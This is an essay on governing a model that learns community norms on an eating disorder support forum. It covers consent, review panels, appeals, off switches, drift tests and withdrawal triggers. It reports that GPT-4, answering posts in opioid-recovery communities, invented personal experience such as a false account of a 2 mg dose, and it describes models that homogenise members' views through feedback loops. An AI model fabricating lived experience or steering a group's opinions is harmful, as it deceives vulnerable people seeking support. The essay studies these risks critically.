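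The communities relied on what Zent and colleagues call *guardians*, one or more organisers who deal with researchers so that everyone else can continue the community's work. Members trusted guardians because they "see it all". One Wikipedia participant compared them to an institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people at American universities.

These findings may overstate how far members trust their organisers, because the study missed the people with the strongest reasons to refuse. The researchers chose communities that were open to collaboration and recruited through organisers they already knew. They had planned to include the Linux community but dropped it on the advice of their contact there, because the researchers' university had harmed it.

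Moderators also have a conflict of interest that an outside study wouldn't create. A model that drafts replies or sorts posts saves them work, so they may be too quick to approve it. They are well placed to reject bad proposals early, but they shouldn't have sole authority to approve a proposal.

A vote of all members is more legitimate, but if the forum just posts a poll, the same 100 people who vote on replies may decide it. The forum could email the poll to everyone, leave it open for a month, and publish the turnout with the result. Members can vote to have a drafting tool, but even a large majority can't consent on behalf of a woman who objects to the tool learning from her account of her stay in hospital.

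Members therefore need a way to withdraw their own posts whatever the outcome of the vote. With DGRO, the forum can delete a post from the pool immediately, but the generator won't change until the next training run. The forum should tell members this when they opt out and give them the date of that run.

Some useful tests need a degree of secrecy. If the forum withholds predictions from a random group to see whether the model is changing people's votes, telling members which group they are in could spoil the comparison. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article drew on the work of the ethicist Sissela Bok to suggest asking people in advance whether they accept such secrecy. The forum could explain that it sometimes shows different screens to different members, and let anyone opt out. The reader added that it is never acceptable to avoid asking because people are likely to say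 no.

### Bright lines

A *bright line* is a rule clear enough that nobody needs to interpret it, and it applies to researchers and members alike. The term came from a Wikipedia member at one of the workshops. Zent and colleagues recommend a procedure that a forum could adapt as follows:

1. Identify what would be hardest to restore once lost, such as trust or volunteers' willingness to help.
2. Write an unambiguous rule to protect each of these, and publish the rules where outsiders will see them.
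3. State what happens to anyone who breaks a rule, such as losing access or facing a complaint to their employer.
4. Give members a way to report violations.

The forum can then approve each project, rely on the published rules, or do both. Communities usually write such rules only after something has gone wrong. Some smaller communities already have them, including r/EDAnonymous, whose moderators set their own rules for research.

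For the eating disorder forum, a good bright line would be that *no automated reply may claim personal experience*. Supportive replies often begin with phrases like "I've been there", so a model trained on them will learn to write them too. These phrases are comforting because they are true of the person who says them. A member who edits a draft and posts it as her own can keep such a phrase if it is true of her, but the forum should block it from replies the system posts itself.

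A published rule doesn't stop people who are willing to break it, as the Zurich researchers were. Zent and colleagues acknowledge that their framework works best with well-intentioned researchers who share the community's values. The forum has more control over its own system because it can build some of the rules into the software. For example, if the model's account has no permission to post, only a person can post its drafts.

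### Who reviews the model before use

Wikipedia has more experience than most communities of reviewing outsiders' proposals. Organisers told Zent and colleagues that a formal research committee once screened these proposals but couldn't keep up with their number and variety. Parts of its work survive as written guidance. Researchers can now read which methods the community considers acceptable, and they register their projects on a public page where interested members can comment. Workshop participants disagreed about whether to revive the committee, but they thought maintaining good rules was an efficient way to deal with so many researchers, although not all researchers follow them.

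A forum that runs one model has far fewer proposals to review, but it still needs to know exactly what it is reviewing. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) addresses this problem for public bodies, whose staff often use standing prompts to tell a language model what role to play and what to consider. These prompts can work like policies, yet they tend to circulate informally, with no record of who wrote them or why.

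Mushkani proposes keeping the prompts in a shared repository that records every change. Each entry states which group wrote it, where it applies, what value it is meant to serve, who consented to its use, and who may see it. The repository can operate under three levels of control:

- **Open:** any registered contributor can propose a prompt, and maintainers remove only spam and unsafe content.
- **Curated:** a maintainer must approve each change, and a release must include prompts from a minimum range of groups and places.
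- **Veto-enabled:** designated organisations can also block a release they consider harmful until a review with a deadline reaches a recorded decision.

The eating disorder forum could keep the same kind of record for each version of its model. It would include the rule for what counts as an accepted reply, the dates of the data, the blocked topics, the filter's threshold, and the text of the label. It should also record who proposed each change, who objected and why the change went ahead. When a bad draft appears, a reviewer could trace it to the version that produced it and see whether anyone had warned about the problem.

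### What the prompt pilot found

Community groups in a large North American city contributed 443 prompts to a pilot of the repository. Mushkani used them with a language model that judged 50 short cases about street design. In each case, the model could favour cars, recommend a compromise, or favour walking, cycling, transit and accessibility.

With a prompt by a single author, the model recommended a compromise in 24% of cases. With prompts from the repository, the rate was 48% to 52% at every level of control. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from using more than one author, since curation and vetoes made little further difference to this rate.

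Twelve people, two from each of six groups, then rated how acceptable the outputs were for their group on a seven-point scale:

| Source of the prompts | Average rating | Spread between groups (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Single author | 4.35 | 0.86 |
| Curated | 4.92 | 0.44 |
| Veto-enabled | 5.48 | 0.66 |

Average ratings were highest with vetoes, but the groups' ratings were closer together with curation alone. Each group had only two raters, so either difference could easily be due to chance. Mushkani presents the pilot as an illustration, not as evidence of general effects.

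The average time to fix a harmful output also fell from 30.5 hours in the open system to 5.6 hours with vetoes. However, these incidents were synthetic and the times depend on assumptions about the workflow, so they don't show how quickly real volunteers would respond at a weekend.

### Capture and over-caution

Mushkani identifies a risk of capture, in which a well-resourced group fills the repository with its own views and presents them as the community's. His safeguards are records of who wrote what, minimum representation, public deliberation, and the minority veto. These help only if the right organisations hold the veto. On the eating disorder forum, a group that promotes restrictive diets could ask for a seat as a representative of members who want to lose weight, and whoever decides on that request has more power than any veto holder.

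The other risk is over-caution, because people who can block a release may block anything that makes a definite recommendation. Suppose six organisations can each veto a release, and each has a 5% chance of objecting to one that is fine. If they decide independently, at least one will object 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). With twelve organisations, this rises to 46%. The approved drafts might contain little more than "please talk to someone", which is safe but may not help the newcomer.

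Mushkani limits the harm a mistaken objection can do by setting a deadline for the review. The review can overrule the objection, so the veto is weaker than its name suggests. It gives a minority a delay and a written answer, which is more than the minority gets from a vote it always loses.

### How large a panel should be

The forum could choose a panel of members at random instead of giving vetoes to organisations. This makes the panel harder to capture, because nobody can campaign for a seat. But a small panel can easily leave out the people most at risk.

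If a group makes up a share p of the membership, the chance that a random panel of n people includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose 10% of members have been in hospital with an eating disorder. A panel of 20 would miss them 12% of the time, and a panel of 40 about 1.5% of the time.

| Panel size | Includes nobody from a 10% minority | Includes at most one | Includes nobody from a 5% minority |
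|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 39% | 36% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 8% | 13% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 5% |

The middle column matters because one person may be reluctant to contradict 19 others about something as private as a hospital stay. A group of 20 is much more likely to have at most one such member than to have none.

These figures assume everyone accepts the invitation. If members who have been in hospital accept half as often as others, they make up about 5.3% of those willing to serve, and a panel of 20 would include none of them 34% of the time. Inviting more people from the same list doesn't correct this bias, although a larger panel reduces its effect.

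Reserving seats is more efficient. The forum could draw three of the 20 members at random from those who say they have been in hospital, and the rest from everyone else. This guarantees that people who have been in hospital are present, and it may allow a panel of 12, which volunteers could manage more easily than one of 40. Members would have to disclose their history to be eligible for the reserved seats, so the forum should let them do so privately and tell the panel only that it has reserved seats.

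Three people out of 20 can still lose every vote, so the panel could require a second review of any release that all the reserved-seat members oppose. It should also rotate the seats often. Zent and colleagues found that communities worry about researchers repeatedly "picking the same brains", which can exhaust small groups and leave them feeling exploited.

### From preferences to rules

Whoever turns a panel's opinions into rules has a lot of influence. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries on its *Model Spec*, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

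On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had earlier training on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the Spec's rules, which makes the 80% figure weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it seems.

OpenAI looked for patterns where people and the model disagreed, which were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Researchers and a language model each turned these patterns into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the outcomes included these:

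| Subject | Decision |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clarified the rule |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused |
| Erotica | Deferred |

OpenAI's account of its review helps explain the refusal. Participants ranked answers to one prompt at a time, so they didn't necessarily consider what would happen if millions of people could produce targeted political messages. The reviewers also asked whether the model could reliably infer a user's intentions and whether a change was practical. On sexual content, OpenAI notes that participants hadn't weighed children's safety or the risk of emotional reliance.

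These are sensible reasons. A sincere preference among the answers to a single prompt can still be a poor basis for a general rule, just as someone who upvotes a kind reply may not endorse everything in it. But the company selected the prompts, recruited the participants, interpreted their rankings and decided which changes to accept. It also lists as a limitation that it didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

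The forum can avoid that last problem with little effort. After the panel has discussed some drafts, a moderator can write the rule she thinks they support, send it to them with three new examples, and ask how the rule applies to each. If the panelists disagree about the examples, the wording needs more work.

### When participation is only decorative

An organisation can consult people and then do what it had already planned. The consultation then makes the decision look more legitimate without changing it, and wastes the participants' time. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that mechanisms like collective alignment help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. The 2025 exercise gave people influence, but OpenAI remains in control because it can decline any proposal.

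One reply is that a panel's influence is worth having even without the final say. OpenAI did change some of its rules, and it published the participants' responses so that other researchers could check its interpretation. Panel members can also notice problems that staff miss. For example, someone who has recovered from an eating disorder may see at once that a cheerful draft about "getting back on track" encourages fasting.

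Mushkani suggests a test that a deployer could apply to this dispute. If outputs and harms are the same whatever rules govern prompts, then governing prompts adds little. The forum can similarly compare the version it submits to the panel with the version it releases, and count the changes the panel caused. If ten reviews produce no changes, either all ten versions were good or the panel has no real effect.

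The forum can test its review process by occasionally including a draft with a serious known flaw and checking whether the panel objects and whether anyone acts on the objection. Panel members should agree to such checks when they join.

Participation can also be a burden. Lane Rasberry, a Wikipedia organiser and researcher, told Zent and colleagues that more researchers want access to the community than it has time for. A forum also draws on its members' limited time when it asks them to vote, sit on panels, read records and answer surveys. If the model saves moderators five hours a week but governing it takes members eight, the forum should ask whether the drafts are worth the extra three hours.

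### Why a recognised body can help

OpenAI's exercise left every decision with the company that makes the model. Gillian Hadfield, whose team studied the Turkana elders' rulings, argues for a different arrangement. The theory she developed with Barry Weingast starts from the observation that most rules depend on ordinary people to enforce them by criticising or avoiding rule-breakers. This works only if people agree on what counts as a violation.

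A small group can reach such agreement by talking. As a group grows and becomes more varied, its members meet more cases that their customs don't cover and disagree about them more often. They then need a recognised body, such as a court, to settle whether a particular act is acceptable. Hadfield and Weingast call this body a *classification institution*. People will reliably act on its decisions only if it has certain qualities, including clarity, stability, neutrality and impersonal reasoning.

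Hadfield and her co-authors have proposed similar bodies for AI systems. A citizens' assembly, an expert panel or a jury would write a specification of acceptable behaviour and publish examples. A system could refer unclear cases to the jury or, when there was no time, use a prediction of the jury's decision. The members would be chosen by a democratic procedure, not by AI developers.

A predictor of the jury's decisions is itself a norm model, so it can make all the usual errors. But because the jury still exists, someone who disputes a prediction can take the case to the jurors, who can give reasons or change their minds. A model trained on upvotes has no such group to appeal to, because the voters never met to consider the question.

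The theory mainly explains what makes a set of rules stable, and stable rules can be unjust. A neutral, consistent panel could approve dangerous advice about fasting for years, so the forum would still need its medical limits. The proposal is also untested, and it may be too elaborate for a small forum whose members can settle most questions in one thread.

### Who can contest an output

The forum should accept complaints about an output from anyone with reason to complain, including people who don't have an account. Complaints may come from the author of a hidden post, a member who received a harmful draft, or a therapist outside the forum who found that the model had helped someone mock her.

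A member may complain that the prediction is wrong because people in the community don't mind posts like hers. A moderator can often settle this by looking at similar posts. Another member may agree that people dislike posts like his but argue that this is no reason to hide his post. More data about members' preferences can't settle that complaint, so it should go to the panel, which needs the power to decide that the community's preference doesn't count in this case.

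If the forum considers only complaints about accuracy, appeals will make the model better at reproducing majority opinion. People with unpopular but legitimate views would lose every appeal, even in a fair hearing.

The reviewer should read the post before she sees the model's score, so that the score doesn't anchor her judgment. She also shouldn't be the moderator who made the original decision. The post's author should receive a reason that cites a rule or a specific harm, because she can't work out what to change from a score of 0.14.

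The forum shouldn't use appeals to estimate how often the model is wrong. Suppose it hides 400 posts a week and 100 of those decisions are mistakes. If authors appeal 20% of the mistaken decisions and 5% of the correct ones, the forum gets 35 appeals and should uphold 20. Judging by appeals alone, it would conclude that 57% of the decisions were wrong, when the true figure is 25%. Relying on appeals would also leave the other 80 mistakes uncorrected.

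Checking a random sample addresses both problems. If a reviewer reads 100 of the 400 hidden posts, whether or not anyone appealed, she can estimate the error rate to within about 8 percentage points. She can also restore the posts the model wrongly hid and look for a pattern among authors who rarely complain. At three minutes a post, the check takes five hours, so a small forum might do it once a month.

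### Who can stop the system

A right to object is of little use unless someone can act on an objection at any hour. The moderators who complained about Reddit Answers had noticed the problem but could not turn the feature off. Before the forum adopts a model, it should confirm that its own moderators can turn the model off without help from the company that supplies it, and they should practise doing so.

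Pausing the model should be much easier than restarting it. Any one moderator could suspend the drafts for 48 hours by giving a reason in the public record. The panel would then decide whether to extend the pause, and only the panel could end it early. A moderator who pauses the model too often would soon have to explain herself, but one unnecessary pause of a drafting tool does very little harm.

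If the panel fails to meet within the 48 hours, the drafts should stay off. Otherwise, people who want to keep the model running could do so by skipping the meeting. Mushkani's veto is similar, because a blocked release stays blocked until someone records a decision.

The same default would be dangerous for a model that sorts posts so that moderators see urgent ones first, because moderators could miss a post from someone in crisis when the model is off. The forum needs a tested fallback, such as a keyword list or a rota of volunteers who read every post in order of arrival. The person who pauses the model should also start the fallback, and the instructions for both should be on the same page.

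## Decide whether to deploy, and when to withdraw

A forum can have a review panel, an appeals process and a working off switch and still be a poor place for a norm model. Gerard and Volkova think DGRO suits communities with stable norms, enough data to estimate density, and values that fit the purpose of the deployment. They say communities that are small, polarised or changing quickly, or that have harmful norms, still need explicit human supervision. They also reject DGRO as an alignment method for a whole platform, because it could entrench dominant norms and hide disagreement. Without governance, consent and redress, they would use it only for analysis.

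### Turning the conditions into tests

Some of these conditions are opposites of each other, so a forum can check them all with six tests.

| Condition for deploying | Evidence that would show it | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data | Accuracy stops rising as the forum adds more replies | How much accuracy the use requires |
| Stable norms | A model trained on last year's posts still predicts this month's votes | How much decline is tolerable |
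| Little polarisation | Members who judge the same replies separately usually agree | Which minority's disagreement should stop the project |
| Harmless norms that fit the purpose | Clinicians find few dangerous replies among the accepted ones | What counts as harm, and who sets the purpose |
| One community, not a platform | The model passes these tests in each community that will use it | Where one community ends and another begins |
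| Governance, consent and redress | Records of a vote, answered complaints and a tested off switch | How much consent is enough |

Gerard and Volkova set no threshold for any of these conditions, so two forums could get the same results and reach opposite decisions.

The paper comes closest to giving a number on how much data is needed. Density reached 95% of its peak accuracy with 50 training pairs in r/askhr, 250 in r/askculinary and 1,450 in r/askhistorians. These figures are less encouraging for a small forum than they look, because 95% of the peak can be a low bar. If the peak in r/askculinary was the 0.57 in the paper's main results, 95% of it is 0.54, and guessing gets 0.50. Density with 250 pairs would then have made only about three-fifths of its full gain over guessing. The paper also doesn't test a truly small community. Its smallest Reddit dataset has about 3,000 pairs, and its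 smallest eating disorder dataset has about 43,000 posts.

To measure polarisation, a forum can ask pairs of members to judge the same replies separately. Two randomly chosen members will agree 82% of the time if every question splits members 90 to 10, but only 58% of the time if every question splits them 70 to 30. The forum should also compare groups, in case the same people are always in the minority.

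The condition about values depends heavily on who deploys the model. A company that sells diet products could decide that a forum that praises fasting is compatible with its purpose. The forum should therefore write down the model's purpose in terms of what happens to members before anyone measures whether the norms fit it.

### The communities in the paper's own tests

Taken literally, these conditions would rule out deployment in many of the communities where Gerard and Volkova demonstrated the method. Eating disorder communities, for example, may reward harmful advice. Groups that document an ongoing conflict are probably polarised, and what they find acceptable could change within days.

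Their defence is that they used public data and did not deploy anything or intervene in a live system. They curated the eating disorder data with clinical experts and with an ethics board's approval. This is a good defence of the research, since they accept analysis in communities where they would oppose deployment.

That still doesn't settle whether DGRO has a good practical use. It is meant for communities that can't easily label preferences, many of which are marginal, informal or organised around a sensitive subject. Those communities seem more likely than most to fail the conditions. A baking forum with settled customs would probably meet them, but its members could label a few hundred pairs of replies without distress. DGRO may therefore be easiest to justify in communities that have little need for it because they can label preferences themselves.

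### Two stricter standards

Talat and colleagues would refuse to deploy a model that issues moral verdicts, however accurate it became. They don't reject machine learning in general, and describe an alternative in which models mainly assist human decision-makers.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) put the burden of proof on the developer instead. They examine machine-learning systems that make decisions about individuals based on predictions about their future. One example is COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They would treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids seven recurring flaws.

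A norm model usually falls outside Wang and colleagues' definition because it predicts people's judgments rather than future events. They call this "automating judgment" and give the example of software that learns to grade essays from past human grades. They write that this approach inherits every limit of human judgment except inconsistency. They don't claim that systems outside their definition are legitimate, so a deployer should check each objection separately.

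| Objection | Wang and colleagues' example | Does it apply to a norm model? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction can lead to a bad decision | Higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend | Yes. Members may dislike a post whose author urgently needs a reply |
| The target differs from the goal | A tool for finding patients in need predicted healthcare costs | Yes, strongly. Upvotes are a poor measure of whether support helps |
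| Training data don't match the setting | Some courts used a risk tool where violent reoffending was far rarer than in its data | Yes. Customs change, and people who left are missing |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A sepsis tool performed much worse in hospitals than its maker claimed | Partly. No future event is involved, but members' disagreement limits accuracy |
| Errors fall unevenly on groups | If groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated tool can't give them equal false alarm rates | Partly. The theorem covers flags on posts, but rankings of drafts can also suit one group badly |
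| People can't contest decisions | A Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | Yes for hidden posts, but hardly at all for private research |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed kidney score would have discouraged patients from looking after their kidneys | Yes, once members know what the model rewards |

The original argument has fairly broad evidence behind it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 documents, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely. They report concrete or partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems, but "partial" evidence can come from a similar system or from their own analysis. They also chose the eight because the stakes were high, and they accept that a travel agency's predictions about who might want a holiday need much less justification.

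The argument that developers should bear the burden of proof applies here better than any single objection, because the people who run a forum can see its data and choose what to build, while a member who suspects that the model is hurting her can see only what is on her own screen. Wang and colleagues provide 27 questions for developers to answer before deployment. They would demand more from developers when a decision imposes a burden, has severe consequences or leaves people with no alternative. Losing the ability to post meets all three conditions for someone who has found only one forum where she can talk about bingeing.

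The two standards suit different uses of the same model. Refusal is the right standard for a system that would decide on its own who may speak, because the main objection to such a system isn't about accuracy. The burden of proof makes more sense for drafts that a volunteer can reject, since evidence can show whether the drafts help.

### A decision for the eating disorder forum

Suppose the eating disorder forum has trained a model and tested it for three months without showing members any output. The forum is deciding whether to use it for research, for drafting replies that a volunteer checks, or for hiding posts automatically. All figures in this example are illustrative.

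| What the forum measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Members whose votes trained the model | 100 of 10,000 |
| Agreement with a random sample of members, on 400 pairs of replies | 72% |
| Agreement with members who have been in hospital, on 400 pairs | 55% |
| Harmful drafts in welcome and practical threads | 3 of 300 (1%) |
| Harmful drafts in threads about food, weight or medication | 24 of 300 (8%) |
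| Planted errors that volunteers caught when checking drafts | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Posts the model would have hidden that reviewers would have left up | 25 of 100 |

A clinician judged which drafts were harmful. In a separate ballot, 71% of the 2,600 members who voted were in favour of allowing a drafting tool.

**The model is worth deploying to study the forum.** It can help the forum learn whether members upvote replies because they mention a lowest weight or despite it. This research needs only the density scores, so the forum can delete the generator to keep anyone from quietly starting to use it. Members can still withdraw their posts, and reports should say that the scores reflect 100 voters.

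If a survey of 300 members answers the question better, the forum should use it. Talat and colleagues add that descriptive work may need approval from an ethics board, because asking people their opinions can count as research on human subjects.

**A model for drafting replies should be deployed only in a limited trial.** The best evidence on this use comes from *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, in which Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) studied five Reddit communities for recovery from opioid use. They compiled the communities' norms from written rules, votes and earlier research. They then had GPT-4 answer support-seeking posts from a set of 17,341, and used another language model, which they checked against human labels, to judge whether the answers followed each norm.

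About 80% of the answers used the communities' own vocabulary, and 75% acknowledged or normalised the person's struggles. But 35% gave prescriptive advice, such as specific doses, which the communities discourage, and only 5% cited a source.

Following a norm could also be harmful. These communities value replies from people who have been through recovery, and about 30% of GPT-4's answers met that norm, which was possible only with made-up personal experience. One answer included a false account of starting on a 2 mg dose and a suggestion to try a lower one. Another, to someone who wanted to stop taking medication for opioid addiction, described the feeling as "completely valid" and didn't mention the risks. Three experts identified these problems by reading 50 posts and answers, so their review shows that such problems can occur but doesn't establish how often.

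GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might give fewer doses. GPT-4 also wasn't trained on these communities' votes, but such training would probably make invented experience more common.

The forum's own figures support only a narrow use, so the trial should exclude threads about food, weight or medication. If volunteers checked 150 drafts a week in welcome and practical threads, about 1.5 would be harmful. Volunteers would miss 15% of those, so roughly one harmful reply a month would reach a member. With the same number of drafts in threads about food, weight or medication, nearly two harmful replies a week would reach members.

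Even the lower figure is uncertain. Finding three harmful drafts in 300 is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, or about three harmful replies a month. The planted errors may also have been easier to spot than real ones. The clinician should also read a sample of members' own replies, without knowing who or what wrote each one, because people give bad advice too.

Checking 150 drafts a week at two minutes each takes five hours. Writing the replies from scratch at five minutes each would take twelve and a half hours. If the panel, surveys and audits take another four hours a week, the model saves three and a half. Twenty welcome messages that a clinician has approved might save nearly as much time with much less risk. Wang and colleagues treat the available alternatives as part of the case for or against a system, so the forum should test the model's drafts against prewritten messages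 for three months and stop using the model if its drafts aren't clearly better.

The 55% agreement with members who have been in hospital is a further reason for caution, since guessing would get 50%. Volunteers can compensate by editing the drafts, but only if they know what those members need, so at least one volunteer should be someone who has been in hospital.

**The model should not be deployed for automatic moderation.** Reviewers found a quarter of the posts it would have hidden acceptable, and its weak agreement with former hospital patients suggests that they could lose more posts than others. Better accuracy would reduce these mistakes but would not answer Talat and colleagues' objection to automatic verdicts. They also note that some legal systems, including the EU's under the General Data Protection Regulation, let people challenge automated decisions that affect their rights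 or legitimate interests.

A simpler alternative is for the forum to publish a rule, such as no calorie counts in titles, and enforce it with ordinary software. The rule will be cruder than a model, but members can read it before they post and argue against it. The model could still rank posts for moderators, provided they read each post before deciding and the forum checks that urgent posts don't end up at the bottom.

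### Testing for drift

If the trial goes ahead, the forum needs to know when the model stops matching its members. Every three months, it can ask a fresh random sample of members to choose between 400 pairs of replies. Suppose, again for illustration, that agreement was 72% at launch and is now 64%. To check whether chance could explain the fall, the forum pools the two results, which gives 68%, and calculates:

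z = (0.72 − 0.64) / √[0.68 × 0.32 × (1/400 + 1/400)] ≈ 2.4

If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 1.5% of the time. Agreement has therefore probably fallen, but the size of the fall is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14 points. With 100 pairs in each sample, z would be 1.2, and the same fall could easily be due to chance.

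As in the test of deference, many members should judge a few pairs each. The forum should compare every result with the launch figure instead of the previous quarter's. Otherwise, agreement could fall by two points a quarter for years without any single fall looking significant. Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. With twelve independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one is 46%, so the forum should confirm an alarm with a second sample before retraining.

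Once a fall in agreement is confirmed, the forum can look for the cause by running the launch pairs through the current model and comparing its choices with the original judgments. If agreement is no longer 72%, the software has changed. If it is still 72%, the forum can ask a new sample of members to judge the same pairs. If their choices differ from those made at launch, either the norm or the membership has changed. If the choices match, the newer threads are probably about subjects the model handles badly.

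### When the model's posts become its data

The drift test can miss a different problem, in which members change to match the model. Suppose 70% of accepted replies on some question take one view and 30% take another. A model that always gives the majority's view writes a fifth of new posts. Members write the rest and repeat the mix of views they last saw on the forum. The majority's share in the next round is then:

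0.8 × 70% + 20% = 76%

Repeating the calculation gives the majority 81% and then 85%. The minority loses a fifth of its share each round and has about 3% after ten rounds. These figures are also illustrative, and they assume that members copy what they see. If members kept writing 70% and 30% whatever they read, the majority's share would rise to 76% and stay there.

People do seem to copy to some extent. *Technohybridism* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI suggestions made people's writing more alike, including one that moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a study in which people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. It recommends evaluating the process that encourages content as well as the content itself. A forum that only checks drafts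 one at a time could approve them all and still lose its minority view.

Human editing may not break the loop. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a biased AI system that alters the messages people send each other, and finds that the bias grows as they form opinions together. On the forum, a volunteer who corrects a draft's facts but leaves its slant would pass it on under her own name.

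In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) explain how such a loop could make a whole group confidently wrong. In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity and tell an AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly reflects her own belief, so she counts that belief twice. The AI then learns from her increased confidence.

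With N − 1 people and one AI, the group settles on a false belief when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be just above 0.1 to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that large groups won't necessarily cross it, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. A forum's norm also doesn't have a true value the way a physical quantity does. The closest equivalent is what members would think if the model had never reported their views back to them.

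Their other evidence is suggestive but weaker. They simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its views from them, and the people's opinions converged. But GPT-4.1-Nano simulated both the people and the authority, so the convergence may partly reflect that model's tendencies. They also found that the diversity of what people wrote to ChatGPT fell and stayed lower after some new versions were released, though it rose in other cases. The drops fit the hypothesis, but a new version can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for.

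Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study what happens when circumstances change and people need to adapt. In their model, each person has an AI assistant that learns her values from her past behaviour and pulls her back towards them. If circumstances change at a steady rate, the person always lags behind. Without social influence, their equations imply that the assistant multiplies this lag by:

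1 + α/λ

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence and λ is how quickly it updates. Both are 0.1 by default, which makes the lag twice as long as it would be without the assistant. The lag is 1.2 times as long if the assistant updates five times as fast, and six times as long if it updates at a fifth of the default speed.

In one simulation, people with a strongly influential assistant stayed badly out of date after a sudden large change, and they kept using the assistant because it still agreed with them. This is a reason not to treat high usage or satisfaction as evidence that a norm model is working. But the result comes entirely from equations and simulations of personal assistants, so we can't use it to predict how long a forum would take to adapt.

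The two papers' recommendations seem to conflict. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, it is better to learn quickly from people, while in Qiu and colleagues' model, giving more weight to people's beliefs can push a group over the threshold. The forum can reconcile the two by retraining often, as long as it takes its training votes only from members who haven't seen the model's output. It should also record which posts began as drafts, even if volunteers edited them, and leave those posts out of the training data.

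The group that hasn't seen the output also makes the drift test more informative. Suppose agreement rises from 72% to 78% among members who see the drafts and falls to 64% among those who don't. If the forum measured only the first group, it would conclude that the model had improved, when the drafts may be changing members' minds.

### Triggers for withdrawal

A deployer is unlikely to look hard for reasons to withdraw a system it has paid for. The health technology company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis tool, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to Wang and colleagues, hundreds of US hospitals adopted the tool before an outside study found an AUC of 0.63. Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version after that study and a series of news reports. Oregon withdrew a tool for screening families after critics published evidence of racial bias in a similar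 tool elsewhere. A forum should therefore let outsiders check its results, and act on failures in similar systems without waiting for its own system to fail.

A forum should also agree on the triggers for withdrawal before launch, when nobody has a working model to defend yet. The thresholds below are illustrative, and each forum would have to choose its own.

| Trigger | What happens | Who acts |
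|---|---|---|
| A harmful draft reaches a member | Drafting stops within the hour | Any moderator |
| Volunteers miss more than 20% of planted errors | Drafting stops until new checkers pass the test | The volunteer who runs the test |
| No qualified reviewer is available for a week | Drafting switches off automatically | Nobody needs to act |
| Agreement falls by 8 points and a second sample confirms it | Drafting stops until a retrained model passes the original tests | The panel |
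| Members who see drafts differ by 10 points from those who don't | Drafting stops and the panel investigates the model's influence | The panel |
| The supplier changes the model | The old version stays, or drafting stops until the forum has repeated its tests | The moderator who manages the software |
| The trial ends without a clear advantage over prewritten messages | Permanent withdrawal | The panel |
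| Members vote to end the project | Permanent withdrawal | The moderators, within a week |

The people in the last column need the passwords as well as the authority. The panel should publish its reasons if it restarts drafting after a trigger. If it overrides the same trigger twice, either the threshold should be changed or the panel should be replaced.

Some triggers should apply even before there is enough data for statistics. At the expected rate of one harmful reply a month, the first trigger would stop the drafts about once a month, and someone would have to investigate each time. If that is more work than the forum can manage, it can't run the model safely.

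After the forum turns the model off, the model's replies stay in old threads, where newcomers will read them and a future model may be trained on them. The forum should label those replies, correct any that a clinician considers dangerous, and contact the members who received them. It should also delete the trained model and any copies of members' posts that it no longer needs, and ask the supplier to confirm in writing that it has done the same.
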